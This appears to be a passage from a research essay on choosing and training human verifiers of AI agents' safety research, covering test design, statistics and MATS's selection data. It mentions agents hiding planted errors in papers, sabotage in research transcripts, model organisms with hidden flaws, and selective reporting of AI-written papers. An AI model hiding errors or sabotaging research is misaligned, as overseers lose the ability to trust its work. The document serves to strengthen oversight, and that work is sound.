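Each approval also becomes less informative when papers are easy to produce. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers, announce the ones that reviewers accept and never mention the others. If reviewers wrongly accept 15% of unsound papers, a developer who submits ten unsound papers has an 80% chance of getting at least one accepted. The same thing could happen inside a lab if agents wrote ten papers on one question and passed on only the most convincing, so the verifier would need to know about the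 other nine.

Software could reject the worst papers first. Lee's AI judge took about 28 minutes per paper, and its integrity check alone would have reduced the number of papers from 135 to 21. That would save experts a lot of time, provided the judge does not reject much sound work.

AI reviewers are less useful for deciding which objections matter. In Kirgis's study, they raised many of the same objections as the human authors but listed them among numerous minor ones. The agents treated all the objections as about equally important and mostly responded by adding caveats, even though the most serious ones called for a new experiment. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, but both papers deserved rejection, so this doesn't show whether it can recognise good work.

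### Whether better judges are enough

Carlsmith gives the strongest case for optimism about empirical alignment research. Agents can be useful without being superhuman, and if they match the best human researchers, people will be judging work at a level they already know how to judge. Companies also have strong reasons to make AI output easier to check, because the difficulty of checking it holds back profitable work in fields such as biology. And agents that can run reliable experiments could help test better ways of supervising AI.

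The point about profit is the weakest of these. A company that sells a bad product usually finds out because customers complain or the product fails, but a lab may not find out that a safety test was misleading until it has deployed the model. Commercial pressure could therefore produce good methods for catching visible failures and do little to help catch the rest.

The point about human-level work is better supported. Authors who read AI-written papers on their own subject found serious faults, and checking the papers against the logs exposed many more. Careful selection and training should therefore help verifiers judge experiments whose records they can inspect. Neither study covers the judgements that worry Bowkis and colleagues most, such as how much can be learned about a more powerful model from a set of honesty tests. They conclude that better judges will not be enough for those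 judgements, which is plausible but untested.

### What to add to a verifier's profile

Work by agents, or with their help, calls for some traits that matter less in ordinary peer review:

| Trait | Why it matters | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|
| Sticks to a correct view when a model suggests a wrong one | People corrected fewer errors with AI help | Measured for groups of crowd workers |
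| Compares the paper with the code and logs | Two thirds of Lee's papers did not match their code | None in these studies |
| Asks whether a dropped idea had a fair test | Kirgis's agents dropped reasonable ideas after weak tests | One of the two authors objected to a sweeping conclusion from a few failed tests |
| Picks out the faults that matter most | AI reviewers mixed serious faults with trivial ones | Kim's scientists agreed on significance only about 60% of the time |
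| Makes different mistakes from the AI checker | Shared mistakes go uncorrected | Measured for groups of crowd workers |

Resistance to wrong suggestions is the closest to a usable measure, but the published results compare conditions, not individual raters, so they do not show whether some people are consistently better at resisting or whether researchers are better than crowd workers. Shi and colleagues also hid the model's confidence from people who saw Sonnet's candidates, so that comparison does not show how those people would respond to a suggestion that sounds certain. Earlier work the paper reviews suggests that explanations can make people accept wrong advice more often, especially when the model is confidently wrong.

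Resistance is also not enough by itself, because a person who ignored every suggestion would score perfectly. A verifier has to reject the wrong suggestions and still benefit from the right ones.

Selecting verifiers who make different mistakes from the AI can conflict with selecting for accuracy. As a group, Shi's raters were slightly less accurate than Gemini but better at correcting Sonnet. If individuals differ in the same way, a lab that hires the most accurate candidates could turn down the person who would have caught most of its AI checker's errors.

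## How a lab could measure and build the skill

To find out who judges agents' research well, a lab has to test people on research whose quality it already knows. Researchers have tried most parts of such a programme, often to test AI models rather than people. There seems to be no published example of a lab combining them, so any estimate of how well the full programme would work is an inference.

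### Where test items can come from

| Source of items | What it tests | What it leaves out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished but unpublished experiments | Proposal appraisal | Whether the problem was worth studying | Done, mostly with AI models |
| Papers with planted errors | Error detection | Mistakes that nobody thought of planting | Done with medical reviewers |
| Claims later upheld or overturned | Error detection, some overall assessment | Wrong claims that nobody has overturned yet | Done in social science |
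| Work that specialists can judge and others can't | Error detection and proposal appraisal outside one's own field | Mistakes that specialists share | Proposed |
| Records of completed projects | Direction-setting within a project, some overall assessment | Directions that nobody took | Proposed |

Unpublished experiments are the easiest items to collect, because agents produce them as they work. Jaffe and Sherburn gathered 1,173 such experiments from the records of 120 TasteVal runs. AI models then predicted each experiment's score from its description and the results of earlier experiments in the same run. A lab could give people the same task.

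Part of every experiment's score is luck. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated how much by running 24 of the experiments nine times each with new random seeds. On the study's error scale, always predicting a repeat of the previous score gave an error of 0.61, and a perfect predictor would have had an error of at least 0.21. A lab should repeat the experiments it uses and drop any pair whose order keeps changing between runs, so that it doesn't mark people down for failing to predict noise.

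People can also forecast an experiment's result before it runs, so the result cannot leak. *rTaste* (2026) has an AI agent register five experiments, give the probability of a stated result for each, and rank the five by how worthwhile they are. All five then run, so even the lowest-ranked experiment gets an outcome. It makes sense to ask for the ranking separately because an experiment can be worth running even if it will probably fail. For *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), three or four researchers forecast each of six AI safety experiments in advance and predicted poorly.

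People who plant errors can plant only the kinds they think of. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise that could add variety, in which a red team would prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and a blue team, with its own agents, would try to find them. They propose this as a way to learn which errors escape review, but those errors would also make good test items. The errors an agent hides on purpose may still differ from the ones agents make by accident, so a lab should also add real mistakes from its own agents' work whenever it discovers them.

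A lab can produce many claims that later tests overturn. When Chen and colleagues had their agents improve a model's benchmark scores, the improvements generalised if the agents worked on three to five benchmarks, but not if they worked on only one. A lab could show verifiers a mixture of such methods with their early scores and ask which improvements will hold up in a Petri audit, where an AI system tries to provoke the failure over several turns of conversation. A candidate could pass this test just by counting benchmarks, so the set would also need broadly tested methods that failed.

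The last two sources in the table come from Bowkis and colleagues, who propose using them to test AI agents and methods of supervising those agents. One is work that a specialist can judge easily but other people can't, with the specialist's verdict as the answer. For instance, AI control specialists could supply the answers to items on control, and interpretability researchers could take the test. This is a fair imitation of what verifiers will face when agents know more than they do.

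It is also only as good as the specialists. According to Baig and colleagues' breakdown, one of TASTE's ten researchers supplied 38 of the 92 preferences that count as correct and another supplied 27, so anyone tested on TASTE would mostly be trying to match two people. A lab that builds its own items should have several specialists answer each one independently and keep only the items they agree on.

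The other source is the full record of a completed project, including its code, drafts and meeting notes. Bowkis and colleagues would cut the record off partway through and test how well an agent continues the project. A verifier could likewise propose the next experiment, but the record contains a result only for the experiment that the researchers chose. TasteVal avoids this problem by running whatever the participant proposes, but each expert attempt cost $9,123 on average, and each task took about 30 hours to design and build. At that price a lab might test a few finalists for a senior role, but not everyone. None of these sources tests how well someone chooses which problem to work on.

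Bowkis and colleagues also propose testing how well agents forecast groups of correlated events. A lab could test people the same way by taking ten findings from an old project and asking how likely it is that each one held up, and then how likely it is that all ten did. Someone who gives each finding a 90% chance should answer about 35% to the last question if they think the findings are independent, but close to 90% if they notice that all ten depend on one assumption. This tests a part of overall assessment that reviewers of single papers never practise.

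### Leaks and borrowed answers

Candidates may already know the answer to an item. Wen and colleagues asked their researchers whether they had read about either idea in a pair, and dropped the three judgements, out of 225, made by people who had read about both. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), participants had to skip any question whose source they thought they recognised. Both methods rely on honesty, which is reasonable with volunteers, but a job candidate who recognises a paper gains by not saying so.

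Unpublished items are safer, but people in the same lab hear about each other's results. Items from other labs would help if those labs were willing to share them. Forecasts of experiments that haven't been run yet are safest. Items also become less useful as people take the test and talk about it, so a lab would need a steady supply of new ones. Jaffe and Sherburn keep TasteVal's tasks secret, which protects them but prevents outsiders from checking them.

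Candidates can also get the answers from an AI model. MATS, the alignment research fellowship, gave many of its applicants for summer 2026 a test of research taste in which they assessed an imaginary research direction. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that 24 of the 393 people who took it were flagged for misusing AI. The flagged applicants scored 64.2 on average, almost the same as the 64.4 of the top tier of honest applicants. If a lab gave such a test without supervision, the scores would partly reflect the AI model's ability rather than the candidate's.

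Banning AI would make the test unlike the job, though. A lab could have candidates answer half of the items alone under supervision and the other half with an AI checker whose mistakes the lab knows. The lab could then see how many of the checker's mistakes each candidate corrects and how many of its correct answers they accept. This method seems to be untried as a way of selecting people.

### How many items it takes

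Suppose a lab wants verifiers who pick the better of two ideas more than 60% of the time. To recognise someone who is really right 70% of the time, it needs about this many independent items:

n = (1.96 × √(p₀ × (1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the 60% standard and p₁ is the person's true accuracy. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false positives, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that a person with accuracy p₁ would pass four times out of five. The formula gives about 180 items. Wen's researchers took nine minutes per pair, so the test would last 27 hours and cost about $4,000 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid. Comparing two people takes about 360 items each, because both scores are noisy.

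Mistakes in the answer key add to this. Wen and colleagues had students check a sample of their pairs against the original papers and found that 11% of the labels were wrong. A typical mistake was to treat a high score as good when a low one was better. Students lost $3 of their $5 fee for any mistake that another student caught, and the one who caught it earned $3. After four rounds, the error rate had fallen to 2.5%. With 11% of answers wrong, people whose true accuracy is 70% and 60% would score about 66% and 58%, and the lab would need roughly 300 items to tell them apart, compared with about 200 if 2.5% were wrong.

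Few candidates will sit a 27-hour test, but there are ways to shorten it.

*Ranking several ideas at once.* Someone who ranks five ideas makes ten comparisons in one go. These are not independent, because a person who misjudges one idea gets several comparisons wrong. For a ranking of k ideas, the number of independent pairs that would be equally informative is about

4.5 × k × (k − 1) / (2k + 5)

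which comes to six for five ideas. The lab then needs 30 sets of five, or 150 ideas, instead of 360 ideas in separate pairs. At four and a half minutes per idea, that takes about 11 hours. All the ideas in a set must have been tested under the same conditions, which is easy to arrange where agents produce around 150 scored methods for one problem, as Anthropic's did.

A lab can save time by asking people how sure they are of each choice, because the choice alone doesn't distinguish someone who strongly prefers the right idea from someone who guessed. If people's impressions are the true difference between the ideas plus random noise, and they report the strength of each impression accurately, about 110 pairs (16 hours) give as much information as 180 pairs with choices alone. Real people report their confidence less accurately, so the saving will be smaller. It also overlaps with the saving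 from ranking, so a lab can't add the two together.

A lab that only wants to know whether a course works can average the scores of everyone who took it, so it doesn't need a precise score for each person. For this, 45 pairs per person (about seven hours) may be enough.

### What selection can gain

Choosing verifiers takes less certainty than certifying them, because a lab can gain a lot on average from a test that is often wrong about individuals. The expected gain is

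gain = correlation × average standing of those chosen

If test scores follow a bell curve, people in the top tenth average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. The expected gain in skill from choosing them is that figure multiplied by the correlation between the test score and the skill the lab cares about. A correlation of 0.3 therefore gains 0.53 standard deviations of skill, and a correlation of 0.6 gains 1.05.

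The length of the test affects the correlation. Suppose that candidates' true accuracy averages 65% and has a standard deviation of five percentage points. (Nobody has measured this spread among alignment researchers.) With separate pairs and no confidence ratings, choosing the top tenth would give:

| Pairs | Hours per candidate | Correlation with true accuracy | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
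| 20 | 3 | 0.42 | 3.7 points |
| 45 | 7 | 0.58 | 5.0 points |
| 180 | 27 | 0.81 | 7.2 points |

The first three hours of testing provide over half the benefit of 27 hours. Giving everyone a short test, then giving a longer one to those who do well, looks like the best use of people's time. A lab with hundreds of applicants could begin with an even quicker test, such as the probability puzzles in the Forecasting Proficiency Test.

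The gains in the table apply to items like those in the test. If accuracy on such items correlated at only 0.5 with accuracy in real work, the gains in real work would be half as large.

Small pools also limit how much a lab can gain from selection. A lab with ten researchers that needs five verifiers can choose people who average only 0.74 standard deviations above the mean. At a correlation of 0.6, it gains 0.44 standard deviations, or about two points of accuracy in this example. Such a lab would probably gain more from training.

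A lab could score people separately on the items that the AI checker gets wrong, to avoid favouring those who share its mistakes. These items would be a minority of a random sample, which would make the separate score noisier, so the lab would need to add more of them.

### A validation study

A lab can't tell from the test alone whether people who do well on it make better decisions at work, or whether training helps. A study with four steps could answer both questions:

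1. *Test everyone.* Forty researchers each judge 45 items. The lab prepares two sets of items, and half the researchers start with each set.
2. *Assign training at random.* Twenty of them spend eight hours on practice cases and learn the right answer after each one. The others get the same training once the study is over.
3. *Test everyone again months later.* Each researcher gets the set they have not seen, plus some items from a newer agent.
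4. *Follow their decisions.* Everyone appraises real proposals from agents, and the lab compares their verdicts with how the projects turn out.

The reviewer trial at the *BMJ* did something close to the first three steps, but its test papers may have differed in difficulty. A lab can avoid this problem by swapping the two sets of items between the halves of the group. No published study seems to have carried out the last step for projects run by AI agents.

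With 20 people in each group and the same spread of ability as before, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about eight percentage points, which is a lot to expect from eight hours of practice. With 50 people in each group, it would have the same chance of detecting a gain of about five points. The last step would need about 85 verifiers to detect a correlation of 0.3 between test scores and later success. Anthropic's human baseline had 28 researchers, TasteVal had 24 and TASTE had ten, so several labs and fellowships would probably have to run the study together.

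#### Getting fair outcomes

If the lab ran only the approved proposals, it would not find out whether the rejections were right. The analyses of NIH grants have this gap. Where a project takes an agent half an hour of training time, the lab can run every proposal. For longer projects, it could run a random one in five of the rejected proposals and count each one five times. It should also assign proposals to verifiers at random, because otherwise the best verifiers may get the hardest cases and look worse as a result.

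The lab has to fix the measure of success in advance, for example a held-out benchmark that neither the agent nor the verifier has seen. A supervisor's general opinion would be a poor substitute. MATS (2026) analyzed mentors' ratings of fellows in four earlier cohorts on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. One general factor explained 60% to 70% of the variation, so the mentors had mostly recorded an overall impression of each fellow.

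#### Learning the test

Practice may teach people about the test instead of about research. Baig and colleagues found that AI models given examples of researchers' preferences often relied on shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked. People could take similar shortcuts if the practice cases and the test had the same authors. A lab can check for this by leaving some types of error out of the training but including them in the test. If trained people improve only on the types they practised, the training is still useful, but the lab shouldn't expect it to help with new kinds of mistake.

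#### Researcher hours

Two rounds of testing for 40 people and one course for 20 take about 720 hours, or 18 weeks of one person's full-time work. At $150 an hour, that comes to $108,000, roughly the price of 12 expert attempts at TasteVal. The lost time matters more than the money, because the participants would otherwise spend it doing or reviewing safety research.

Much of the testing could happen during ordinary work. If one in 20 of the papers a verifier reads is a test item, someone who reads ten papers a day completes 45 items in about 90 working days. The lab loses 5% of its reviewing time and gets a record of how the verifier performs under normal conditions. Verifiers would have to know that some papers are tests, so they might start hunting for fakes. The lab would also have to make sure that no one builds on a planted result.

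#### Questions without answers

Even a successful study would cover only decisions with a measurable outcome. A lab can get somewhat closer to the question of scheming by using model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw to study it. Verifiers could read the safety evidence on several models, some with a hidden flaw, and estimate how likely each model is to have one. The lab knows which models are flawed because it put the flaws there. But it doesn't know whether people who catch these flaws would also catch one that arose on its own in a more capable model.

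A good score could do harm if it led a lab to trust someone's verdict on a question the test never covered. The lab could reduce this risk by reporting results separately for each type of judgement and marking overall assessment as untested when the test had no suitable items for it.

### What labs and institutes do now

Published studies have mostly chosen researchers by experience, as Chen and colleagues and Baig and colleagues did. Kim and colleagues gave their 45 scientists written guidelines but no training or calibration session. In Wen's study, the students who checked the answer key practised on 50 examples and had to show a low error rate, while the experts qualified by background.

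MATS has the most developed publicly documented selection process. It chooses people to do alignment research, not to judge agents' research, but it tests some of the same abilities. According to MATS, applicants for early 2027 take a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Applicants for empirical research who pass the first stage then take one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical skill. One applicant spent about an hour and a half on the taste test (*My MATS 11.0 application experience*).

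In the summer 2026 round, mentors ranked 47% of applicants in the test's top tier as people they would like to take on, compared with 12% in the bottom tier. Across pairs of one ranked and one unranked applicant, the ranked applicant had the higher taste score 63% of the time, roughly what a correlation of 0.3 with the mentors' preferences would produce. MATS's score for the rest of the application distinguished the two groups about equally well (62%).

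MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* finds almost no correlation between the taste test and the application score, so using both should predict better than using either alone. If the two scores are independent and normally distributed, the 63% would rise to about 68%. The two halves of the taste test correlated at 0.64, and MATS suggests that one half might be enough.

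Scores that agree with mentors' rankings may still not predict how good someone's work will be, though, and the mentors may have seen the scores before they made their rankings. In three MATS cohorts, for example, a coding test predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of the fellows' work. Part of the reason may be that nearly everyone who got in had a good score, which left little variation to predict from.

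The closest thing to a validation study is MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, which compares earlier applications with mentors' later ratings. The applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings for three cohorts of 55 to 67 people. Those figures overstate how well the applications predict ratings, because the analyses of the last two cohorts used at least seven predictors, and with so few people, seven columns of random numbers would explain 11% to 13% of the variation. MATS did not include the taste test because the summer 2026 fellows had no ratings yet when it did the analysis in May.

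MATS chooses its mentors by reputation. *MATS mentor selection* describes a "chain of trust" in which MATS picks advisers, the advisers pick mentors, and the mentors pick fellows. This is practical because staff can't be experts in every branch of AI safety, but any blind spot the advisers share can pass to the mentors and fellows. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that fellows thought their research taste had improved by 1.35 points on a ten-point scale. Medical reviewers also thought their training workshops would help, but their later reviews were no better.

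The UK's AI Security Institute treats human judgement as a research problem. Voudouris and colleagues call for a research programme on five weaknesses in human supervision, including limited attention and the difficulty of checking work beyond one's own expertise. Through its Alignment Project, the institute also asks which cognitive and social processes make it easier or harder for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Neither the paper nor the project description includes a test for choosing reviewers. There also seems to be no public account of how Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind select, test or train the staff who review their agents' research.
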